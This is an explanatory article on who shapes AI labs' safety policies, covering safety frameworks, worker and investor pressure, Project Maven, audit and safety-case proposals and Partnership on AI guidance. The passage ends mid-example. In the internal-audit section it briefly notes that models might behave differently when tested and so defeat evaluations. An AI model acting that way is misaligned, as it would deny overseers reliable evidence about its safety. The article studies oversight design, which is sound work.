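# Who Shapes AI Companies' Safety Policies, and How the Labs Carry Them Out

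## What corporate AI policy is and who tries to shape it

Corporate AI policy is the set of rules an AI developer makes for its own conduct. These rules cover how it trains and tests its models, how it secures them against theft, when it releases them, how its own staff may use them and what it discloses. Public policy affects the developer from outside, through law, regulation and government purchasing. Companies, governments, academics and campaigners disagree about how much to leave to each. The dispute mostly concerns the frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google DeepMind (Gemini) and Anthropic (Claude).

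### What each kind of policy governs when a lab releases a model

The large AI labs each have a safety framework, a published policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities the lab tests for and what it must do when a model has them. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. A framework contains capability thresholds, levels of dangerous capability that require stronger safeguards against misuse, theft or unintended behaviour once a model reaches them. For example, before a lab decides whether to release a new model, testers might find that it can carry out most of a cyberattack without help. If that puts the model over a threshold, the framework governs what happens next, including whether the lab sells the model at all, which customers get it, which requests the model must refuse and who in the company signs the decision.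 When the lab releases a model, it also publishes a system card, a document that describes the tests, risks and safeguards.

Public policy governs other parts of the same release. It determines whether the company can legally sell the product in a given country, which documents it must give regulators, who pays if the model causes harm, and the penalty for breaking the rules. A lab's management can rewrite its own safety framework when it likes, but it cannot change the law.

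OpenAI's 2019 release of GPT-2, a text-generating model, was governed almost entirely by corporate policy, since no AI law obliged the company to hold the model back. OpenAI worried about harmful uses, so it published the model in phases and reviewed the social effects of earlier versions before deciding whether and how to release a more powerful one. It cited its 2018 charter to explain this approach, because the charter made safety and security a factor in what it would publish. The charter was a voluntary commitment, which is a public promise that no law obliges a company to keep.

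### Who can influence a company

*Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest* (Cihon, Schuett and Baum, 2021) surveys who can change the way a company governs its AI, and includes the GPT-2 case among many others. It identifies nine types of actor: managers, workers and investors inside the company, and business partners and competitors, industry consortia, non-profits, the public, the media and governments outside it.

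Managers have the most direct influence because they write the policies and set up the processes meant to carry them out. They can also bring in outside advisers, with mixed results. Axon, which sells equipment to police forces, followed its ethics board's advice not to sell facial recognition to law enforcement. Google dissolved its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council soon after launching it, amid an outcry over its members.

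Workers settle many technical details themselves, and they can press management in ways ranging from a remark in a project meeting to an open letter, a walkout or a leak to the press. Cihon and colleagues argue that managers have a reason to listen because skilled AI staff are hard to hire and replace. They expected that reason to weaken if universities trained many more such people or demand for them fell.

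Investors have had less influence in practice than their formal powers suggest. Shareholders can vote on resolutions, sue, sell their shares or replace the board, but activist investors won only 76 board seats from 205 campaigns in 2019. The founders of Alphabet, Google's parent company, hold most of the votes without owning most of the shares. Amazon shareholders proposed resolutions in 2019 and 2020 about the sale of the company's facial recognition service to governments. The US Securities and Exchange Commission stopped Amazon from blocking the vote, but the resolutions failed.

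Public shareholders may soon matter more at OpenAI and Anthropic. In June 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had filed confidentially for a stock market listing, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. Vedomosti's *OpenAI будет готова к IPO в 2027 году* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has since said the company will be ready to list in 2027, without giving a date, and that Anthropic applied on 26 October 2026 to list on Nasdaq.

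Outside groups mostly influence companies by making some decisions less attractive. Insurers could require safety measures as a condition of cover, as they already do in cybersecurity. Competitors set examples. IBM said in 2020 that it would stop selling facial recognition to law enforcement, and Amazon and Microsoft soon did the same, though all three were also under pressure from the protests after the police killing of George Floyd. Non-profits do research and run campaigns. Those that cooperate with companies can go only as far as the companies will tolerate, while those that fight them may achieve nothing or provoke a backlash. Some non-profits also take money from the firms they study. The American Civil Liberties Union judged its 2018 campaign against Amazon's facial recognition sales a failure, two years before Amazon stopped selling the technology to the police. The public influences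 companies through what it buys and how it votes, the media through what they uncover, and governments through regulation, taxes, liability rules and their own purchases.

Cihon and colleagues list opportunities to influence corporate AI policy but do not measure how much each one matters. They acknowledge that their cases are to some extent a convenience sample. They wrote before any frontier lab had a safety framework, and many of their examples concern who may buy a product, which outsiders can see far more easily than a lab's internal test results.

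### Project Maven

Cihon and colleagues' main example of workers and the press acting together is Google's withdrawal from Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme to help analysts identify objects in drone footage with AI. Google won a contract in September 2017 and tried to conceal it behind another contractor, ECS Federal, as The Intercept (2018) reported. Someone, probably an employee, leaked the project to the news site Gizmodo, which published the story in March 2018. Employees then signed an open letter against the work, and nearly a dozen resigned. Cihon and colleagues count more than 3,000 signatures, while Castelino's *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (2018) gives about 4,000. On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract. She said that the backlash had been bad for the company, according to Android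 Authority's *Google to end controversial military AI work after employee backlash* (2018). Six days later Google published principles that ruled out many kinds of weapons and surveillance work. Kelleher's *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) linked the principles to the months of debate inside the company.

Google's concession was limited. It kept working on Maven until the 18-month contract ran out in March 2019, and when it announced the decision, it had not promised to refuse other military AI contracts. But it did give up substantial expected revenue. The Intercept reported that executives had played Maven down as a $9 million contract, while the company expected the work to grow to $250 million a year.

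The same tactic did not work reliably at other companies. In 2018 Microsoft employees published an open letter opposing the company's bid for a Pentagon cloud contract, but Microsoft went ahead with it. About 6,000 Amazon employees asked their company to stop using AI for oil extraction. That was more than had signed at Google, though Amazon's workforce was much larger. The employees also had the support of a shareholder resolution, but management continued the work.

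In 2018, Google workers ended one contract and won a written pledge on weapons and surveillance, but the pledge lasted only until management removed it from the company's principles in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, co-wrote a blog post that cited global competition for leadership in AI, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026). On 27 April 2026, more than 600 employees asked Google's chief executive to refuse classified military work. Google signed a classified agreement with the Pentagon at four o'clock that afternoon, according to a source in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). Biddle's *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (2026) reports that Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer, resigned in October over the company's military contracts.

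The 2026 deal between Google and the Pentagon also shows what can happen when corporate and public policy conflict. The agreement allows "any lawful government purpose", according to Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026). Under the agreement, the system should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Google cannot veto lawful government decisions and must help adjust its safety filters when the government asks. In effect, Google left the limits on use to public law. After Anthropic refused to drop its own limits on the same two uses, the Pentagon barred it from defence work in February 2026 and labelled it a supply-chain risk. By April the two sides were in court, according to News India Times' *Google Workers Petition CEO Pichai To Refuse Classified AI Work With Pentagon*.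 A lab can set its own terms, but a government that dislikes them can punish the lab commercially without passing a law.

### The organisations

Of the organisations in the table below, only the labs can decide whether to release their own models. The other four have to influence those decisions through persuasion. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose founding documents also name a public purpose. Google DeepMind answers to Google's management.

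One of those four began as part of another. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005 to study large questions about humanity's future, and the political scientist Allan Dafoe founded the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) within it in 2018. GovAI says it became an independent non-profit in 2021. According to FHI's closing statement, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's fundraising and hiring from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

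FHI and GovAI also shared a main funder, Open Philanthropy, which has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving. By July 2022 it had given FHI over $20 million, according to EA Forum's *Future of Humanity Institute*, and GovAI nearly $3 million, according to EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI*. More recent totals may be quite different.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) does related work at Cambridge. The Partnership on AI (PAI) brings together companies, civil society groups, academics and others to agree on recommendations.

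| Organisation | Founded | Type | Main funding | What it produces | Power over a lab | Status in late 2026, unless dated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2015 | Public benefit corporation under a non-profit foundation | Investors and sales | AI models, a safety framework, system cards | Decides on its own models, within the law | Preparing for a stock market listing |
| Google DeepMind | 2010, as DeepMind | Part of Google | Alphabet | AI models, a safety framework, model reports | Decides on its own models, under Google's management | Active |
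| Anthropic | 2021 | Public benefit corporation | Investors and sales | AI models, a safety framework, system cards | Decides on its own models, within the law | Applied in October to list on Nasdaq |
| FHI | 2005 | Oxford research institute | Philanthropy | Research papers and books | No formal power; ideas and former staff | Closed in April 2024 |
| GovAI | 2018 | Non-profit, independent since 2021 | Philanthropy (2022 figures) | Research, advice, fellowships | No formal power; advice and former staff | Active |
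| CSER | 2012 | Cambridge research centre | Philanthropy and research grants | Research and policy advice on catastrophic risks | No formal power; advice | Active (2025) |
| PAI | 2016 | Multi-stakeholder non-profit | Companies and philanthropy | Shared guidance for developers | No formal power; members choose whether to follow | Active (2025) |

Some of these people are closer to the labs than "no formal power" suggests. GovAI's *Team* lists Dafoe as a senior director at Google DeepMind, responsible for frontier strategy and governance. GovAI's board includes Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023. Former GovAI staff have also gone to OpenAI and Anthropic. An institute that trains the people who later write a lab's policy may well affect that policy, but the effect is hard to trace, and those people then work for the lab.

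### Who writes the rules and who checks them

Two questions divide these parties: who should write the rules, and who should check that companies keep them.

The case for letting industry write the rules is that developers understand their systems better than legislators do and can move faster. Detailed law on a fast-changing technology is hard to draft. Voluntary rules can also gain legal force, because regulators and courts sometimes accept compliance with an industry standard as good enough. Whoever drafts the standard may then end up drafting part of the law. Cihon and colleagues see promise in this but warn that industry bodies can pool their members' money to lobby against the public interest. *A multilevel framework for AI governance* (2023) takes a middle position in which companies both follow regulation and govern themselves, and governments hold them to account.

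A company that checks its own conduct has an obvious interest in the result. One remedy is an external audit of whether the company's rules are adequate and whether it follows them. Another is to make the company's promises enforceable. The US Federal Trade Commission already encourages firms to publish privacy policies and prosecutes those that break them, and it could conceivably treat published AI principles the same way. But enforcement does little if a company can easily afford the penalty. Facebook settled with the commission in 2011 over breaches of its privacy policy, and the violations continued. It settled again in 2019 for $5 billion, in a year when it made nearly $18.5 billion in profit.

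Whoever writes a lab's safety rules need not be the one who checks whether the lab follows them. A lab can write its own safety framework and let outsiders audit it, or a legislature can write the rules and rely on the lab's own reports to check compliance.

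## Research institutes: FHI, GovAI and CSER

Researchers at FHI, GovAI and CSER who write about company practice usually want AI labs to adapt risk management methods from other hazardous industries, such as banking, aviation and nuclear power, before inventing new ones. They also want labs to state their safety claims in a form that outsiders can check. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) compares AI with air travel, where passengers rely on the laws, institutions, norms and technology behind flying rather than on an aircraft maker's publicity about safety. AI companies had little of this in 2020. More than 80 organisations had published AI principles, but these were not binding, and outsiders usually could not tell whether a company followed them.

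### Claims that outsiders can check

The 2020 report grew out of a workshop in April 2019 and lists 59 authors. Of the five who led the work, two were at OpenAI, two were at CSER, and one had done part of the work while at OpenAI. Others came from FHI, the Partnership on AI, Google and several universities. The report's central term is "verifiable claim", a statement that could be false and that people can test with evidence and argument. A lab makes a verifiable claim if it says an outside team tried for a month to extract private data from its model and failed, but not if it just says it takes safety seriously.

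Brundage and colleagues recommend ten mechanisms for producing such evidence, four of them institutional. The most ambitious is third-party auditing, in which a lab gives an independent auditor access to confidential material and the auditor reports whether the lab's claims are true. Labs have good reasons to keep some things from the public, such as trade secrets, personal data and details that would help someone misuse a model, but they can also use those reasons to avoid scrutiny. An auditor can check the lab's claims against this material without making it public.

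Labs should also run red team exercises, in which testers act as attackers and look for weaknesses. They should pay bounties to outsiders who find bias or safety flaws, as software firms already do for security bugs. And they should share reports of AI incidents, although a company that admits a failure embarrasses only itself, and its competitors also learn from it. To make this easier, a neutral third party could collect the reports under a confidentiality agreement and remove the names.

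Three more mechanisms concern software. An audit trail is a log of how people designed, trained, tested and ran a system. Like a flight recorder, it lets investigators reconstruct what went wrong. Interpretability researchers try to explain why a model produces a given output. Brundage and colleagues want more of this research aimed at auditing, but warn that a misleading explanation could lead people to trust a system without good reason. Privacy-preserving machine learning lets a developer train a model while protecting people's data. In federated learning, the raw data stays on each user's device and only updates to the model leave it. Differential privacy adds statistical noise that hides what any one person contributed.

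The last three proposals concern hardware. Chip makers could build security features into AI chips, so that a lab could guarantee, for example, that a model will never leave a particular chip. One or more labs should measure in great detail the computing power that a single project uses. An auditor could then compare the figure with the computing power available to the company, and a large gap would suggest unreported work. Governments should also pay for more computing power at universities, because academics cannot test claims about very large models without it.

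Most of these requests are mild. On auditing, Brundage and colleagues ask only for a task force to research how to conduct audits and who should pay for them, partly because nobody had yet established techniques for auditing AI systems. They also accept that nobody can verify every important claim about AI, and that private auditors should complement government regulation rather than replace it.

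### Safety cases

For auditing, Brundage and colleagues point to the assurance case, a tool engineers already use in safety-critical industries. An assurance case about safety, called a safety case, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In one common format, Claims-Arguments-Evidence, the developer breaks a main claim into smaller claims, attaches evidence to each and explains why the evidence supports the claim.

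Suppose a lab wants to show that it can safely offer a model to the public because the model will not help a novice make a biological weapon. It might argue first that the model refuses dangerous requests, and second that people who get round the refusals still learn little that they could not find elsewhere. It could support the first claim with the results of a red team exercise, and the second with a trial that compares novices who had the model with novices who did not. A sceptical auditor could then ask whether the red team was skilled enough, whether the trial's task was too easy, and whether the lab had considered that someone could steal the model and remove its safeguards. The burden is on the lab to show that the model is safe.

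The method does not carry over fully to AI, because developers have weaker evidence. In some safety-critical fields, engineers can prove mathematically that software meets a requirement, but those techniques were still at an early stage for machine learning in 2020. A lab's safety case therefore depends mostly on tests, which cover only some of what a model might do.

### The Windfall Clause

Evidence helps outsiders judge a company's claims about the present, but something else must hold the company to its promises. Brundage and colleagues suggest legally binding commitments and cite an FHI proposal, *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), as an example. Under it, AI companies would commit to giving away a large share of any profits too high for a firm to earn without AI breakthroughs that transform the economy. The money would benefit humanity broadly, especially people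 harmed by the technology, such as workers who lose their jobs to it. Firms would sign before any of them had a serious prospect of owing anything.

The formula works like an income tax, with higher rates on higher slices of profit. The brackets depend on the size of the world economy, so ordinary growth and inflation do not push a firm into them. O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a firm that makes $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when the world produces $268 trillion (all in 2010 dollars). The firm's profit is about 1.9% of world output, so it spans three of the four brackets.

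| Profit as a share of world output | Profit in this bracket | Rate | Amount owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | $268 billion | 0% | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | $2,412 billion | 1% | $24.12 billion |
| 1% to 10% | $2,320 billion | 20% | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | $0 | 50% | $0 |
| Total | $5,000 billion | | $488.12 billion |

The firm would give away just under a tenth of its profit. A firm in 2019 would have had little reason to fear this, because it was so unlikely to make enough profit to owe the money. O'Keefe and colleagues assume a 1% chance of such profits and a payment of $488.12 billion every year from then on. Discounting future payments at about 10% a year, they estimate an expected cost of $649 million in 2019. That is about 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor, the drug company Gilead Sciences, gave in 2015.

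The estimate is sensitive to the discount rate. At exactly 10% over the 41 years to 2060, the expected cost is roughly $1 billion, more than twice Gilead's donation. The published figure fits a rate closer to 11%. Either sum is small for a large technology company. This matters legally because American courts judge a board's decision by what the board could expect at the time. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the clause to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005. Investors had valued the company at only $100 million earlier that year, but the options eventually earned him more than $5.3 billion before tax.

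Elected governments could instead tax the profits and spend the money. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that this might be better overall, but argue that the clause needs only the agreement of individual firms, while a tax needs a political majority. They add that the clause could send money across borders, which most taxes do not. *Democratising AI* (2023) calls the clause a middle-ground approach and cites concern that taxes may be insufficient if a few labs monopolise the profits.

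Evasion is a harder objection to answer. A firm could use loopholes or creative accounting, or simply break its promise. O'Keefe and colleagues think careful drafting would prevent some of this, but they admit that the clause probably can't stop a firm that deliberately flouts its legal commitments. Signing costs a firm little because it is very unlikely ever to have to pay. But if the payment fell due, the firm could save hundreds of billions of dollars a year by escaping it, and would probably be one of the most powerful companies in the world.

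### Three lines of defence inside a lab

A company also needs people to check that it keeps its promises. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) describes which teams in an AI lab would fill each role in a risk management scheme common in banking. The scheme divides risk work between the people who take risks, the people who help and challenge them, and the auditors who check both. It spread after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, when regulators began to recommend it. Schuett is a GovAI researcher who also co-wrote the 2021 survey of corporate governance with Cihon.

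In a lab, the people who build the models take the risks. A research lead would be responsible for the risks of a project, with managers above the research leads and one executive, such as the chief scientific officer, at the top. Schuett advises against splitting the executive's role because shared responsibility is easily diluted. The builders look for possible harms, estimate how likely and severe they are, reduce them, and report to the board.

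A risk management team and the legal and compliance staff would support the builders with expertise and challenge their work. A chief risk officer would be accountable for the whole process. Schuett would generally not give this work to the safety, ethics or policy teams that many labs have, even though they seem suited to it, because they rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management.

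Internal audit, the last of the three, is a team independent of management that reports directly to the board. Part-time directors learn most of what they know from the executives they are supposed to oversee, so they need another source of information. Before a model's release, for example, the research lead might report that it passed its safety tests. The risk team would ask whether the tests covered the right dangers. Internal audit would assess whether the lab's whole process of testing and review can be trusted, and would tell the board if it cannot.

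The scheme has well-known weaknesses. The builders often have more to gain from profit than from caution. The risk team may be too close to them, may lack the skill to challenge them, and sees only what they choose to show it. When several groups are in charge, each may assume that another has dealt with a problem. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the scheme reduces risk, even though most listed companies use it. The evidence for internal audit alone is somewhat better, but some of it is thin. In one survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited units. The survey measured only what managers believed, and AI labs differ from these companies.

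In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) makes a more specific case for auditors at labs. He lists several reasons why a lab's tests for dangerous capabilities could mislead its leaders. The lab may never have tested for a particular danger. Test results may not carry over to the real world. The testers are often the people who built the model and want to release it, so they may play down bad results. Most tests measure only how a model behaves, so they would become unreliable if models learned to behave differently when tested. Any of these faults would also undermine a safety case that relied on the tests.

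Safety frameworks create a similar conflict of interest. The frameworks that Schuett examined commit labs to pause if their safeguards are inadequate. Since a pause would be extremely costly, the people who judge the safeguards have a strong incentive to call them adequate. Auditors could sit in on meetings, interview staff and read documents to check whether the judgement was genuine. They could also hear from whistleblowers in confidence, so that an engineer who worried that a lab was about to release a dangerous model could go to someone who does not work for the head of research.

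Using public information up to 2024, Schuett found that the labs had some unusual governance structures but few ordinary ones. Anthropic, for example, had a trust that could elect and remove some of its directors. The leading labs did not seem to have an internal audit team, a chief risk officer or a risk committee on the board. He discusses OpenAI's board, which dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. The directors reportedly felt that Altman had withheld important information from them. Schuett says that a gap between what executives and directors know can have very serious consequences, though he does not claim that auditors would have changed the outcome at OpenAI.

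Schuett acknowledges that internal auditors slow things down. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and he thinks an audit could have added weeks or months. Senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors who are formally independent, and few people know both auditing and AI. For these reasons he wants external auditors as well, although they know less about the company, may not get to see sensitive information and usually examine it only at one point in time. He also thinks governments will eventually have to regulate, because labs should not be able to "grade their own homework".

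### What experts agreed on in 2023

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a GovAI survey on how widely experts shared these views. The survey covered labs that aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. The researchers invited 92 experts from labs, universities, non-profits and elsewhere, and 51 (55.4%) replied between 26 April and 8 May 2023. About half of those who replied worked at labs. Respondents rated up to 50 statements about what labs should do, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The statements came from existing and planned company practice, published proposals and conversations with experts.

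The average score was 1.39, and on average 85.2% of respondents agreed with each statement. Assessing risks before release and testing for dangerous capabilities scored highest, at 1.9. Outside audits of models, safety restrictions on how people use them, and red teaming each scored 1.8. Telling other labs before releasing a powerful model scored lowest, at 0.4, and was the only practice without majority support. Respondents also gave weak support to avoiding sudden jumps in capability between models (0.6), letting labs scrutinise each other (0.7), and notifying governments or affected people before a release (0.9 each).

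The practices Schuett had recommended did fairly well. Internal audit scored 1.3, and a chief risk officer and a board risk committee each scored 1.4. But when asked about company-wide risk management frameworks, which other industries use, a quarter of respondents answered "I don't know". Schuett and colleagues suspect that many of them did not know what the term meant. If so, some experts on AI governance do not know what other industries do, which is a little awkward for the argument that labs should learn from those industries.

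Lab staff were the most enthusiastic group, averaging 1.54, against 1.36 for civil society and 1.16 for academics. They seemed less keen than others on some practices that would reduce the labs' control. For example, they averaged 0.5 on notifying a government before release, while academics averaged 1.5. They averaged 1.4 on pausing development after finding dangerous capabilities, against 1.9 for everyone else. But they were keener than the other groups on scrutiny by rival labs. None of these differences on individual statements was statistically significant.

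The survey probably overstates how much people agreed. Schuett and colleagues say their abstract wording raised the scores. People who agree that labs should commission outside audits may still disagree about who chooses the auditor, what the auditor sees and what happens after a bad result. The researchers also admit they probably favoured experts they already knew. They invited few people from fields such as safety engineering, even though the institutes often hold up aviation and nuclear power as models.

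### Grading the labs' frameworks

By September 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and a smaller company, Magic, had published safety frameworks, which the research organisation METR had helped to popularise. Thirteen more companies had promised to do the same. GovAI's *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes seven criteria for assessing these frameworks, each graded from A to F. An A means any further improvement would be marginal, and an F means almost every part needs work.

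| Category | Criterion | What the grader asks |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Credibility | If the company followed the framework, would it keep risks acceptable? |
| Effectiveness | Robustness | Does the framework allow for uncertainty? |
| Adherence | Feasibility | How hard are the commitments to meet? |
| Adherence | Compliance | How likely is the company to keep them? |
| Adherence | Empowerment | Do the people who carry out the framework have the power to do so? |
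| Assurance | Transparency | Can outsiders understand the commitments and the reasons for them? |
| Assurance | External scrutiny | Do third parties examine the framework? |

The criteria are broken down into 21 more specific indicators. One is whether the framework explains, step by step, how its tests, thresholds and safeguards would keep risks acceptable. Such an explanation would be much like a safety case for the whole policy. There is no agreed standard for acceptable risk, so each company chooses its own, and a grader has to judge that choice too. Following good industry practice is not enough for a high grade. Alaga and colleagues say that the ideal framework might even forbid a lab from training frontier models until someone can formally prove them safe.

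Graders could apply the rubric in three ways. They could survey outside researchers. They could use the Delphi method, in which experts grade separately, discuss their reasons and then revise their grades. Or they could commission an audit by someone with access to confidential documents and key staff. The method affects which criteria they can grade well. An outsider can judge transparency by reading the published framework, but needs to know what goes on inside the company to judge whether safety staff can stop a release in practice.

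Alaga and colleagues hope that public grades will make companies compete to have the best framework. They also want regulators to practise this kind of assessment before a law requires it. However, the rubric does not recommend specific commitments, so a company with a D may not know what to change. Two careful graders could also easily disagree. The rubric gives all seven criteria equal weight, although some probably matter more than others, and a lab could earn an A for transparency by clearly explaining a policy that would not work.

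### How the institutes reach the labs, and how close they are

Some of the institutes' influence comes from working directly with lab staff, as in the 2020 report. The 2023 survey included an online workshop where 21 of the invited experts discussed how to implement good practices. The researchers described a simple model of what might follow, in which companies experiment, best practices emerge, standards bodies write them down, and legislators turn the standards into law. They saw their survey mainly as a way to help identify best practices.

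The institutes also advise governments or give them material to work with. Before the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of CSER, who co-wrote the 2020 report, helped compare companies' published statements with 42 practices the British government had proposed. The comparison turned the government's recommendations into a checklist that outsiders could use to assess the labs.

People also carry ideas between the institutes and the labs. The Windfall Clause paper lists its lead author, Cullen O'Keefe, as a GovAI researcher with an OpenAI email address. Four months later, the 2020 report listed him under OpenAI alone. Dafoe, now at Google DeepMind, co-wrote both while at FHI, and Toner, the former OpenAI director, co-wrote the 2020 report.

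Critics can reasonably ask whether researchers this close to the labs will tell them what they don't want to hear. A researcher who hopes for a job at a lab, or who depends on its staff for information, has a reason to be tactful. People who move between the institutes and the labs may also come to share assumptions without intending to. Schuett encourages joint work with industry but tells scholars to watch for industry capture, in which companies gain influence over the research meant to examine them. Money is a weaker part of the objection, since the known funding of FHI and GovAI came mainly from philanthropy.

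The counterargument is that distance from the labs also has disadvantages. In his article on internal audit, Schuett relied on public information, so he could say only that labs did not "seem" to have auditors or risk officers, whereas someone inside would have known. Whether a proposal works also depends on practical details, such as who runs the tests, when they run them and what an auditor can safely see. People who have worked in a lab know these details and may find its managers more willing to listen.

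The institutes' proposals call for outside auditors, internal auditors whom managers do not control, and eventually regulation, so they do not read like a defence of the labs. If closeness to the labs has affected the work, it is more likely to show in how mild the proposals are. The 2020 report recommended a task force on auditing, the Windfall Clause needs a company's consent, and the rubric gives grades without penalties. But an institute with no power over a lab would probably have to keep its proposals mild even if none of its staff had ever worked at a lab.

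## The Partnership on AI: agreeing on practice with civil society

The research institutes sometimes write with lab staff but decide for themselves what to recommend. The Partnership on AI (PAI) works mainly through joint drafting. It argues that company practice is sounder and more legitimate when companies, civil society, academics and the media draft the guidelines for it together. In *Prioritizing Safety and Responsibility* (2023), PAI argues that AI companies and civil society must examine the risks of AI models jointly, and that only collective action can produce ways to reduce those risks and hold companies accountable.

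In the summer of 2023, after the White House secured voluntary commitments from AI companies, PAI welcomed the commitments but said that turning them into working safeguards would require input from more groups. A year later, in *Developing General Purpose AI Guidelines* (2024), it called this multi-stakeholder process "essential" and urged the European Union to learn from PAI's experience. PAI does not want its guidance to replace regulation.

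Joint drafting could improve a policy because company staff know what is practical and outsiders have less reason to play down harms. It could also produce a weak compromise, since each party can refuse to agree.

### GPT-2 and publication norms

Some of PAI's early work on AI developers' conduct followed OpenAI's release of GPT-2. OpenAI held back the full model for nine months in 2019 because it feared that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. In February it released the smallest version, with 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). It released versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

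Between releases, OpenAI looked for signs of misuse and worked with outside researchers. A group at Cornell asked people how credible they found the model's writing. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, and the 774-million-parameter version, which was already public, scored 6.72. OpenAI cited this small difference as a reason to release the full model, and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

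In August 2019, while OpenAI was releasing GPT-2 in stages and still withholding the full model, two computer science graduates published a replica of the same size. Withholding a model achieves little if others can soon reproduce it, so staged release would work better if many labs agreed on when to use it.

In 2021 PAI released *Managing the Risks of AI Research*, which addressed the wider question of how researchers should publish risky work. PAI asked researchers to disclose more about their methods, including the computing power they used, and to discuss the possible consequences of their work. It recommended that research managers consider those consequences earlier in a project and commend staff who identified problems. It also asked conferences and journals to consider possible harms in peer review and to set up a separate review process for risk.

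These recommendations suited academic papers better than commercial products. OpenAI had released GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, as an online service in 2020. Customers could use the model without getting a copy of it, and OpenAI could cut off anyone who misused it. A company that offers a model this way has to decide who gets access, which safeguards to use and what to monitor. PAI dealt with those decisions in its next major project on AI safety.

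### How PAI makes a document

That project became the Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*. Foundation models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are large models that developers can adapt to many uses.

PAI formed a steering committee on safety-critical AI in December 2022. By the following summer, according to PAI, the committee included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, IBM, Meta, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the philanthropic organisation Omidyar Network and several research institutes. PAI and IBM hosted a workshop in April 2023 to formally start the project. A working group met over the summer, and Madhulika Srikumar, who leads PAI's work on AI safety, ran the drafting. PAI's board also consulted experts in fields such as civil rights, labour and the media.

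PAI published the first version on 24 October 2023, a week before the UK's AI Safety Summit. In its press release that day, PAI said it would take public comments until 15 January 2024. Commenters said that responsibility for a model extends beyond the company that trains it. PAI responded with a report on open models in July 2024, and that November it published checklists for three kinds of release.

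People from more than 40 institutions took part, but eight of the 15 working group members PAI lists worked at technology companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Five worked at research or policy organisations, including GovAI, and two worked at PAI itself. None came from a media organisation, although PAI counts the media among the groups it brings together.

Contributing to the guidance did not commit anyone to follow it. PAI says the guidance should not be read as the view of the contributors or their employers. Executives from Meta and Microsoft praised it in the press release, but one was vice-chair of PAI's board and the other was its founding chair. Neither promised in those statements that their company would adopt it.

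### How the guidance works

A company using PAI's website first chooses the type of model and the type of release. The site then displays the practices that apply.

| Choice | Category | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Specialised narrow purpose | Models with a limited task and lower potential for harm, such as music generators |
| Model | Advanced narrow and general purpose | Chatbots, image and voice generators, and some scientific models |
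| Model | Paradigm-shifting or frontier | General-purpose models well beyond the current state of the art |
| Release | Open access | Anyone can obtain the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work |
| Release | Restricted | People can use the model only through a service that the company controls |
| Release | Closed | Only staff and a few outside testers can use the model |
| Release | Research | The company releases the model mainly to share knowledge |

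If a model fits more than one type, the company should choose the more capable one. For example, PAI puts a voice-cloning tool in the middle category, even though it does only one thing, because people can use it for impersonation. The company should also return to the guidance at each stage of a phased release and after a major update, such as adding video to a text model.

PAI lists 22 possible guidelines. Each has baseline practices, which PAI suggests as a minimum, and most also have recommended practices that go further. More guidelines generally apply to more capable and more widely available models, but the full set applies to frontier models under restricted release, not to openly released ones. PAI advises frontier developers to use staged releases and restricted access until they have shown that their safeguards are adequate.

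The guidelines address a wide range of harms. PAI's 2023 overview lists bias, hate speech, invented facts, non-consensual images, pollution, the treatment of workers who label data, and help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. Srikumar said the guidance bridges the different views of risk held by AI scientists and AI ethicists. But PAI does not rank the guidelines, so a company could do well on energy reporting and badly on weapons testing and still say it follows most of them.

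The guidelines also vary in how easily an outsider could check them. One baseline practice is to pay data workers more than the local living wage, which an auditor could verify from payroll records. Another is to give outside testers "sufficient" access to a model, but a company and its testers could disagree about how much access is sufficient. PAI wants companies to decide in advance when they should not release a model but does not set capability thresholds for them.

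### One frontier model under two kinds of release

Suppose a lab plans a frontier model that can browse the web and carry out tasks for users. The lab will sell access through its own online service, so this is a restricted release and all 22 guidelines in PAI's checklist apply.

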